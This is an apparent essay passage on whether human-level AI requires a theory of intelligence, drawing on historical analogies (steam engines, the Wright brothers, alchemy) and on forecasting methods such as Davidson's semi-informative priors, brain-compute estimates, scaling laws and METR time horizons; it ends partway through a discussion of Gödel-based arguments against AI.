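Theory also saves developers money. The best step size used to change with a network's width, so settings that worked in a small network failed in a large one. Mathematicians worked out how to rescale the settings, so developers can now tune a small, cheap network and carry the results over to a large one.

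However, nobody can use these results to tell whether a finished network will be able to translate a novel. Jamie Simon and colleagues want a theory of broad averages, like the physics of gases, rather than a description of everything. Even if they get it, it may not be a theory of intelligence in the sense that the no-theory argument requires. They have a big advantage over brain scientists because they can record every weight in a network at every moment, but the network's complexity holds them back.

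### Why understanding might have to come first

The simplest reason to think that builders need a theory is that computers follow instructions. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, wrote that a researcher couldn't get anything original from a machine without having "painstakingly instructed it how to be original". Arthur Samuel had already written a counterexample, a checkers program that learned, and Michie recalls that it eventually played far better than Samuel did. Claude Shannon's 1961 suggestion, a computer whose parts have no easily described job, was another way to avoid the need for such instructions.

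John McCarthy made a more modest claim, that human-level AI would require conceptual breakthroughs. The history of computer Go supports this claim, since programs stayed at amateur level until researchers had new ideas. But a breakthrough in method is much less than a theory of intelligence. Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaGo's value network were breakthroughs, but neither explained what intelligence is.

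In 2006 the computer scientist Peter Kassan argued in *Skeptic* magazine against plans to build AI by modelling the brain. Neuroscience had no unifying theory, he wrote, so "We don't know what to build, much less how to build it." Biologists had studied the roughly 300 neurons of a tiny worm for about 40 years, but nobody had a computer model of its nervous system. The human cortex has about a thousand trillion connections. Kassan calculated that a simulation with one line of code for each connection would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows, and he called the chance of finishing it "effectively zero".

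The worm example is a good argument against trying to copy a brain piece by piece, but it is weak evidence about machines that aren't copies. The calculation assumes that someone has to write the connections by hand, which nobody does for a neural network.

The physicist David Deutsch is sure that AGI is possible, but he argues that building it requires a theory of intelligence first. In a 2012 essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argues that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object as precisely as anyone likes, and a brain is a physical object. Yet he thought that the field had made no progress in six decades. People are special because they create new explanations, he argues, and until philosophers understand how, programmers won't know what to program. He compared hoping for AGI without that understanding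 to expecting skyscrapers to fly once they are tall enough.

Deutsch also explains why programmers can't avoid the problem, in passages that readers criticize in detail in the online discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. Suppose a program is meant to explain dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies. If programmers specify the task by listing acceptable explanations, the program can't produce a new one, because they had to think of them all first. They also can't breed an intelligent program by making random changes and keeping the best results, because the judge of those results would already need to be intelligent.

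In his point about the list, he overlooks that people can often check an answer they could not have found. One reader replies that a program could test proposed explanations against existing data. That test is too easy to pass for dark matter, since countless bad theories also fit the data, but checking proposed answers works well in mathematics. A proof checker applies simple rules and can confirm a proof that it could never have discovered. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a forum post that applies Deutsch's ideas to language models, claims that they only remix their training text. That is hard to believe now that AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

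Deutsch is right that breeding an intelligent program by such tests needs an intelligent judge, but billions of people can do the judging. Language models learn from what people have written and from people's choices between answers, and people can do both without a theory of what makes an answer good.

Deutsch thinks only one idea may be missing. He argues that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the idea must lie in the small difference between human and ape DNA. A reader of the online discussion pointed out a gap in this argument. If intelligence needs A, B, C and D, and chimpanzees already have the first three, then D may be tiny, but someone who has only D still lacks most of what intelligence needs.

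According to *Unseating the Inevitability Narrative*, a favourable review by William Dembski, Erik Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that nobody has grounds to call AGI inevitable, because there is no theory of what it would mean for a machine to have a cognitive life. Larson doesn't say that AGI is impossible. He thinks researchers can't reproduce abduction, or inference to the best explanation. For example, someone who sees a wet street in the morning concludes that it rained, although a burst pipe would also explain it. The possible explanations are practically endless, yet people somehow consider only a few.

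Computers had been doing this in one narrow field for about fifty years. Michie describes DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from measurements. For one compound, 11,428,365 structures fitted the chemical formula. DENDRAL cut these to 22,366 using one kind of measurement, and to a single structure when chemists added a second kind. But chemists had supplied the rules it used, so Larson could fairly say that people had done the hard part.

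His evidence from language was weaker. If a committee refuses a group a permit because "they" feared violence, "they" means the committee, but if "they" advocated violence, it means the group. Dembski reports that machines did no better than chance on such puzzles. But language models had scored about 90 percent on a standard set of them in 2019, two years before the book came out, and the models' developers had no theory of meaning.

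### Training in place of design

Temperature conversion is a small example of how developers manage without a theory of intelligence. A programmer who doesn't know the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, F = 1.8C + 32, can't give it to the computer, but can write F = aC + b, start with any values for a and b, and have the computer adjust them whenever its answer differs from a Fahrenheit thermometer's reading. After enough readings, a will be close to 1.8 and b close to 32. The programmer didn't need to know these values, only to have a way to measure errors and a formula flexible enough to include the right answer.

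When the result is two numbers, the programmer can read them and learn something about temperature, but nobody can work out how a language model writes by reading its billions of numbers.

In 1973 Michie wrote, "Algorithms, then, are theories." He meant that anyone who programs a machine to do something has explained how to do it, which was true as long as people wrote the programs. Developers today understand the short procedure that adjusts a network's numbers, but not the enormous program it produces. Michie also thought that drawing general rules from examples was the ability most central to intelligence and the least understood. Training now gives machines much of that ability, although the theory is still incomplete.

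Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that AI has usually advanced when general methods with more computing power overtook programs built on researchers' own understanding of a task. Building in that understanding helps at first but later holds the program back. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, for example, teams that programmed in what they knew about words, sounds and the human vocal tract lost to teams whose statistical methods used much more computation. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in ways of discovering things rather than what people have already discovered.

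If Sutton is right, people who insist on a theory of the mind before they build anything may be slowing themselves down. Chess supports him, since David Levy expected little progress without conceptual advances and faster search proved him wrong. Go supports him less clearly, because faster search of the old kind would not have been enough. AlphaGo began with experts' games and language models begin with human writing, so people still supply knowledge, but now as examples instead of rules. And even if search and learning keep improving with more computing power, as Sutton expects, they may not reach human level.

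### What people and nature have made without a theory

Evolution produced human intelligence by variation and selection, which shows that intelligence can arise without a theory of it. But evolution took billions of years and used more organisms than any laboratory could. Any species able to ask the question would also find that evolution had produced intelligence on its own planet, even if it fails to do so almost everywhere else. Human evolution is therefore weak evidence of how soon engineers could succeed by similar means.

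Steam engines are a closer comparison. Thomas Savery had a steam pump in 1698, and Thomas Newcomen had a commercially successful engine in 1712. The French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first good theory of the limits of steam engines in 1824, though he mistakenly thought heat was a fluid that passes through an engine without being used up. But the early builders knew some physics, including that condensing steam leaves a partial vacuum and that the atmosphere will push a piston into it. They could also measure how much water an engine raised per bushel of coal, which was what their customers cared about.

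People often cite the Wright brothers as builders without a theory, but the brothers had quite a lot of one. They used an equation for lift:

L = k × S × V² × C

Here L is the lift, S the area of the wing, V its speed, and C a number that depends on its shape and angle. The constant k is for the pressure of the air, and engineers had long used a value of 0.005. The German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal had published values for C. When the Wrights' 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had calculated, they built a wind tunnel and tested many small model wings. They concluded from their measurements that k was only about 0.0033, so a wing would produce a third less lift than engineers would calculate using 0.005. They also worked out how to design propellers by treating each blade as a wing that moves in a circle.

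The Wright brothers had no explanation of why a wing produces lift. Mathematicians worked one out in the same decade, but it played no part in the 1903 aeroplane. The brothers' success is therefore good evidence that engineers with accurate measurements can do without a deep theory, but it is weak evidence that knowledge is unnecessary.

Two of the best-known doubters had more scientific training than the Wrights. Lord Kelvin wrote in 1896, as an opinion without an argument, that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning. The astronomer Simon Newcomb reasoned that doubling every dimension of a flying machine gives its wings four times the area but makes the machine eight times as heavy. He therefore thought that one big enough to carry a person would be too heavy without some new metal or new force.

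Newcomb was right that a machine twice as large in every dimension has to lift twice as much weight per square foot of wing, but he missed that lift grows with the square of speed, so flying about 41 percent faster is enough. Builders also don't have to enlarge every part equally. In his most careful statement, Newcomb denied only that known materials and machinery could make a practical machine for flying long distances. The Wrights' best flight on 17 December 1903 covered 852 feet, so it didn't strictly refute him, but later aeroplanes did within a few years.

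Ernest Rutherford's "moonshine" remark of 1933 is more awkward for people who trust theory, because hardly anyone understood the atomic nucleus better. He knew that a fast particle could split an atom and release more energy than the particle had carried. He was also right that this method used far more energy than it produced, because nearly all the particles missed. But he did not know that neutrons can split uranium, which chemists in Berlin discovered in 1938. Physicists soon found that each split releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms, and this chain reaction made the first reactor possible in 1942.

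Alchemy is the best example for the view that building such a machine requires a theory of intelligence. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold by heating, dissolving and mixing. Many were skilled experimenters, but none of their methods could have worked, because an atom is gold only if it has 79 protons in its nucleus, and chemical reactions only rearrange electrons. In 1980, physicists in California made a minute quantity of gold by firing atomic nuclei at bismuth. If today's AI is like alchemy, developers could keep improving their methods forever without reaching human level.

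Alchemists also had no way to tell whether they were making progress, since turning lead yellower doesn't bring it closer to being gold, but engine builders could test each change and keep it if the engine raised more water. Similarly, before germ theory, doctors who tried to balance the body's "humours" failed for centuries, but in 1796 Edward Jenner introduced vaccination against smallpox without knowing what a virus was, because he could check whether vaccinated people caught the disease.

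AI developers are more like the engine builders and Jenner, since they can measure whether a new model does a task better than the last one. But measurable progress can still fail to reach the goal, as adding floors to Deutsch's skyscraper will never make it fly. The best evidence that AI progress is different is that a single model now does many kinds of work that once seemed to need separate programs.

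### Whether anyone would know it had worked

Defenders of the no-theory argument can reply that AI developers lack the clear test of success that aircraft engineers had. Legg and Veness, who were trying to advance the field, also thought that researchers couldn't reliably measure progress without a more precise definition of intelligence.

This is partly right, but "flight" needed a definition too. Other inventors had made short powered hops before 1903, and people still argue about which of them count. The Wrights' claim to be first depends on conditions such as pilot control and sustained flight. Observers could agree on those conditions fairly easily, but they agree much less about what counts as general intelligence. GPT-5 scored 57 percent on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, while a later model, GPT-5.5, scored less than 1 percent on the third ARC-AGI test.

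The lack of an agreed test matters most to developers when they need feedback for training. A computer can score a game of chess or check whether a program runs, and readers can compare two short stories. Scoring how well a research group was run over five years is much harder, because the results come late and depend on many other things. That alone could slow progress on such work. But developers can keep improving AI on tasks they can score without agreeing on a definition of intelligence. If a machine eventually met all the proposed definitions, the dispute over which is correct would hardly matter.

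### What the missing theory changes

The lack of a theory of intelligence is not evidence that human-level AI is impossible. Deutsch's argument from physics gives a reason to think it is possible, though simulating a brain in full detail might take more time and memory than anyone will ever have. Larson is right that human-level AI isn't inevitable just because it is possible.

Reliability is a more serious problem. Engineers who have tested a bridge with 40 tons can be confident that it will hold 20, because they understand how loads affect structures. Nobody can predict a neural network's untested behaviour so confidently from its tested behaviour, and testing every possible input is impractical. Kassan points out that even a grid of 8 by 8 black or white squares has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, or about 18 quintillion. At a billion tests a second, that would take almost 600 years. KataGo's defeats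 by a much weaker program are an example of this unreliability. Retraining did help KataGo, so Kassan went too far in thinking that a faulty network couldn't be fixed, but KataGo's developer had no theory that could rule out another successful attack.

Builders without a theory also find it hard to know how much their methods can achieve. The early steam engines turned only about half a percent of their fuel's energy into useful work. Their builders could see improvement by comparing one engine with another, but no one explained what set the limit until Carnot did, 112 years after Newcomen's engine. AI developers can likewise measure what their latest model does, but they have no equivalent of Carnot's limit for later models.

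## Forecasting human-level AI without a theory

A forecaster can measure how much AI has improved without knowing how much more improvement is needed to reach human level. The translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for ignoring this problem. Hubert Dreyfus used it for the belief that every improvement in a program, however trivial, is progress along a line that ends in human-level AI. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said this belief was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was "making progress towards landing on the moon".

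A monkey at the top of a 30-metre tree has covered less than a ten-millionth of the distance to the moon, and it can't get further by climbing. A forecaster who extended its progress in a straight line would be wrong about both the distance and the method.

Comparing AI progress to climbing a tree to reach the moon is persuasive because astronomers have measured the distance to the moon. Nobody has measured the distance to human-level AI, so a critic who says that today's systems have covered little of it is guessing as much as an optimist is. The objection is a good reason to doubt that all progress in AI is progress towards human level, but not to think that human-level AI is far away.

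### Mitchell's four fallacies

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* lists the first-step fallacy as one of four errors that make people overconfident about AI. Mitchell's examples are Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. People greeted all three as steps towards general intelligence. She was right to be suspicious of the first two, since today's general-purpose models owe little to either. But GPT-3 is a direct ancestor of models that now write, program and do mathematics. People couldn't have told from the announcements which system was the real step, because all three sounded much the same.

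Another error, which also lay behind the Dartmouth proposal, is to assume that whatever people find easy will be easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Mitchell thinks far more unconscious work goes into that second than Ng assumed. Her warning also applies to forecasters who rank tasks by how long people take to do them.

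Mitchell takes a third error, "wishful mnemonics", from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976, McDermott complained that researchers who name part of a program UNDERSTAND may fool themselves into thinking it understands. He advised them to name it G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone. Mitchell says the names of tests mislead people in the same way. For example, machines outscored people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation but still lacked a general understanding of language.

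The last error she describes is assuming that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites evidence from psychology and neuroscience that people's bodies and emotions shape how they think. This is the weakest of her objections to forecasts of human-level AI, because the evidence is about how humans think. A machine may do the same work differently, and models without bodies have already proved difficult theorems.

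Mitchell concludes that judging progress properly requires a better scientific understanding of intelligence. Forecasters who can't wait for that understanding have tried several methods that don't require it, but in each one they must guess something they would otherwise learn from a theory of intelligence.

### Starting from ignorance

A forecaster might know only that researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956 and have not succeeded. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating probabilities from such limited evidence. Under this rule, someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last N days should assign a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) to it rising tomorrow. After three sunrises, the probability is 4/5. The rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations.

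*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied Laplace's rule to AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. With 64 years of failure by the end of 2020, the rule gave a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected this answer because the same rule would have given researchers a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also rises to 99 percent if the forecaster counts months instead of years, even though the evidence is the same.

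His solution was to start with a much lower chance of success in the first year, 1/v. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/(n + v). To get the chance of success within m more years, multiply the chances of failing in each of them:

(n+v−1)/(n+v) × (n+v)/(n+v+1) × … × (n+v+m−2)/(n+v+m−1)

Nearly everything cancels, leaving (n+v−1)/(n+v+m−1). The chance of at least one success is 1 minus this, or

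m / (n + v + m − 1)

Counting 70 failed years since 1956 and looking ten years ahead gives these results:

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of success in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12.3% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% |

If the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, seventy years of failure have lowered the chance for the next year only to 1/370, because someone who never expected quick success learns little from its absence. A forecaster who uses this method and gives less than a 1 percent chance of success in the next ten years must have thought in 1956 that human-level AI would probably take about a thousand years. People can believe that, but they need a reason beyond not knowing how long it would take.

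The method depends mostly on v, and a theory would help in choosing it. Davidson looked at reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years. He preferred values of v between 100 and 1,000, with 300 in the middle, and called his arguments for them fairly weak. A theory of intelligence might show whether AGI belongs with those technologies or with attempts to turn lead into gold by heating it.

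Counting years also treats a year of research in 1956 as equal to one in 2026, when researchers have far more computing power. A forecaster could instead count each doubling of computing power as one attempt. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computing power that developers use to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Fourfold growth is two doublings a year, or 20 in a decade. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that computing power has doubled 70 times since 1956 and that the first doubling had a 1/300 chance of producing AGI. Then n and v are still 70 and 300, but m is 20 instead of 10, so the chance for the next decade rises from 2.6 to 5.1 percent. If growth slows to one doubling a year, the chance falls back to 2.6 percent.

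Davidson found a bigger difference with his own data. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4 percent when he counted years, 8 percent when he counted researchers' work, and 15 percent when he counted computing power. After combining the approaches and allowing a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8 percent chance by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other assumptions he found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent by 2036.

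A reader discussing *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's model, objects that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", so assigning it a probability is meaningless. Davidson agrees that a constant chance of success is unrealistic. But he also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order, and these models gave similar answers after the first few decades.

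A more serious limitation is that the method ignores everything AI can already do. In 2021, Davidson thought this made the method's near-term probabilities of AGI too high, because the best systems were nowhere near it. With today's systems, it probably makes them too low.

### Comparing machines with the brain

Some forecasters use the human brain as evidence of how much computation intelligence requires. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, concluded in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second were probably enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. In the same year, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used estimates of this kind to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a machine comparable to the brain, then projected when someone could afford it. Her median forecast was around 2050.

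The simplest version of the calculation uses the lifetime of a 30-year-old, which is about a billion seconds. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in that time. Developers have trained language models with more computation than that since about 2022, and those models were not at human level. So either the estimate for the brain is too low, or machines learn less from each operation than people do. Cotra had allowed for this by also considering much larger amounts, up to about 10⁴¹ operations for all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. Forecasters would need a theory of learning to choose between the lifetime and evolution estimates, which differ by a factor of 10¹⁷.

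Sarma and colleagues add that estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes can shift the forecast by decades. How far an error shifts the date depends on how fast computing power grows. A thousandfold error is about ten doublings, so correcting it moves the date by about 20 years if computing power doubles every two years, but by only about five if computing power quadruples every year.

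Later versions of Cotra's forecast gave earlier dates because computing power and the efficiency of training had grown faster than she assumed. A 2025 analysis using newer data gave a central date of around 2030. These revisions correct the inputs but don't test the main assumption, that a machine with as much computation as a brain could do what a brain does. Mitchell's point about the body applies to this assumption, since a child learns partly by moving around and handling things, and a count of brain operations leaves out what that experience contributes.

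### Scaling laws

Forecasters can also extend trends in AI itself. The best-known are the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2020. They found that a language model's average penalty for predicting the next token falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power, C:

penalty = A × C^(−0.05)

Here A is a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the penalty by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A penalty of 2 would fall to 1.78, raising the probability the model typically gives to the correct token from about 14 to 17 percent. Sarma and colleagues write that such laws have been surprisingly consistent over several orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore predict fairly well how a much larger model will score on this measure before training it.

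But no one can tell from a penalty of 1.78 whether a model will be able to prove a theorem or run a shop. A theory of intelligence would connect the penalty to such abilities. Without one, forecasters use test scores, but a trend on one test soon ends because scores approach the maximum. When Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, came out in early 2025, the best models got about 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

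Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that forecasters also can't predict scores on tests nobody has written yet. Sarma and colleagues add that developers may improve scores by aiming at the test instead of the ability it is meant to measure.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon puts easy and hard tests on one scale by measuring every task in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

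1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to do the task and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. It gives each AI system six attempts at every task.
3. It fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time a person needs.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

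The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would take, and the system is usually several times faster. Its chance of success varies among two-hour tasks and can be far from even on a particular one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

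METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 130.8 days since 2023. A tenfold rise takes about 3.3 doublings, or about 21 months at the slower rate and 14 months at the faster one.

Progress in early 2026 was fast even by these standards. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports an earlier forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance of exceeding 15 hours. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. When METR added the Mythos preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length.

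To predict an arrival date from the trend, forecasters have to decide what horizon counts as human-level. The table extends both rates from 12 hours in February 2026 to three possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Date at 130.8 days each | Date at 196.5 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | Autumn 2028 | Early 2030 |
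| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.7 | Summer 2030 | End of 2032 |

With a theory of intelligence, we might be able to tell which threshold, if any, is right. But raising the threshold from a month to a whole career delays the forecast date by only three to five years, because the growth is exponential. The choice of threshold therefore matters less than whether the trend will last and whether it applies to other kinds of work.

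On the first question, METR finds that exponential growth fits the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. However, a curve that will eventually level off looks exponential at the start, so the data can't rule out a later slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that horizons have recently been growing tenfold a year but predicts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and can't keep doing so once it takes up a sizable share of their computing budget.

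METR says that a horizon of eight hours would not let AI do every job. It timed people who were new to a project, and an experienced employee might do the same work much faster. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, because they have clear instructions and a computer can score them. AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

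Estimated time horizons depend even on which tidy tasks are used. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a different set of machine-learning problems and got about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure. But its horizons doubled about every five months, close to METR's rate. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though from very different starting points, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

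If AI's time horizon in some kind of work is a thousand times shorter than in software, it needs ten more doublings to reach the current software level. That would take about three and a half years at the faster rate and five and a half at the slower one. The delay is this short only if the lagging ability improves as fast as software ability does. Nobody has a theory that implies it must, and Mitchell's warning that tasks easy for people can be hard for AI is a reason to doubt it for physical work.

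When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still the best model, Second Thoughts wrote that METR's trend showed little about AGI except that the most aggressive forecasts were wrong. The trend still shows little to anyone who reads a date for AGI straight off the chart, but the case against the most aggressive forecasts is weaker now that time horizons are growing faster than the long-run trend.

### How the trends have held up

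The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. It measures how often AI agents produce work at least as good as a human professional's on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. In October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

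So AI has also improved very quickly at work that a computer can't easily score. This is strong evidence against the idea that progress is limited to tests with an answer key. It is weaker evidence about whole jobs, because a freelance project comes with a description of what the client wants and ends on delivery, whereas many employees also have to work out what is worth doing.

A trend can also speed up if AI helps to develop better AI. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's combined index of test scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast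 since October 2025, so the company had made about two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and thought that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Employees had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026).

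Infobae also reports two weaknesses that METR saw in its own estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR found no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation.

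The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, perhaps less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that AI's help with some parts of research will soon extend to all of them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks unaided, and its figures show that the agents' help with research is still uneven.

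| Kind of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that part of the improvement since March may also come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. It also says that researchers credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models, though some said the company's coding assistant had contributed to the latest model.

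OpenAI's overall acceleration also looks smaller than Anthropic's. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's index of model abilities has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, estimates for the industry's best models since late 2024. The two companies measure different models over different periods, so their figures don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

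Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They also expect that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will.

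The chasm is a good reason not to extend METR's software trend to every kind of work, although the Remote Labor Index suggests that performance outside software is rising quickly too. Their argument about organisations concerns adoption, which is a separate question from capability, because an AI system could do all the mental work a capable person can do years before most employers work out how to use it.

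### Current forecasts

Forecast dates for human-level AI have moved much closer in the past few years. The table gives central dates from four sources. The first three rows come from Sarma and colleagues, and the last combines the two forecasts by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

| Forecast | Earlier central date | Later central date |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers: machines outperform people at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
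| Metaculus, a public forecasting site: AGI by the site's own criteria | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (in early 2026) |
| Comparison with the brain's computation | About 2050 (in 2020) | About 2030 (in 2025) |
| Hassabis: AGI | 2030 to 2035 (in December 2025) | 2028 or 2029 (in October 2026) |

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, gives a median of three years to AGI, or about 2029. OpenAI has a narrower goal, which is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* said that the company was making strong progress towards this goal and that its agents could already do the work of a research intern.

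Sarma and colleagues think the shift is more convincing because several independent methods agree on its direction. But the forecasters all saw the same new models and often read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately. The forecasts also use different definitions. Metaculus needs criteria that someone can check, and these are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI, which probably makes its date earlier. The latest survey in the table was done three years ago, in 2023, so its respondents could not have known about most of the progress since.

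A long run of revisions in one direction also suggests that forecasters were too slow to respond to what they already knew. If they had used all the available evidence well, new information would have been about as likely to push their dates later as earlier. This doesn't mean that today's dates are still too late, because forecasters may have overcorrected.

Experts disagree widely even when the question is precise. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave at least an 81 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30 percent or less. AI solved one about a year later, when it proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

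Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement over when AGI will arrive to different expectations about how progress works. Some forecasters think more computing power and AI-assisted research will be enough, and expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Others think current methods need new ideas. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a leading critic of the current approach, argues that language models can't reach human level because they lack a model of the world, sensory experience and the ability to plan. In 2024 he still said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", which puts his central forecast in the 2030s, though he added that it could take much longer.

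Investment is a less direct forecast. When Sarma and colleagues wrote, large technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which they presumably wouldn't do if they expected progress to stop. But the companies that spend the most are often the ones that make the boldest predictions, so their spending doesn't independently confirm those predictions. They may also be investing because they fear falling behind competitors.

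Sarma and colleagues conclude that forecasters have too few settled predictions about AGI to know how reliable their methods are, and they advise governments to prepare for several possible dates instead of relying on one. They also say people should reconsider a late date if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if it automates more than half of AI research. The software milestone could arrive in 2027 if the faster trend in time horizons continues. OpenAI's agents cannot yet automate that much research, since they still fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

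## Present claims about what AI can never do

LeCun expects human-level AI eventually and doubts only that language models will reach it. Other critics say machines will never match human thought, or will never reason, understand or discover anything. Some of them have new reasons, which could be sound even if every earlier prediction of this kind was wrong.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic fails to prove some true statement. A formal system is a set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems, so a computer can list everything it proves. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For each system the theorem covers, Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, that is true exactly if the system doesn't prove it. If the system proved G, it would also prove the opposite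 of G and be inconsistent. So a consistent system never proves G, and G is therefore true.

Mortimer Taube, an American information scientist, used Gödel's result against AI in *Computers and Common Sense* (1961). The philosopher John Lucas gave the argument its standard form in the same year, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in two later books. It has four steps:

1. A computer that produces mathematics is equivalent to some formal system.
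2. If that system is consistent, there is a true statement G that the computer can't prove.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician is not a computer, and no computer can match one.

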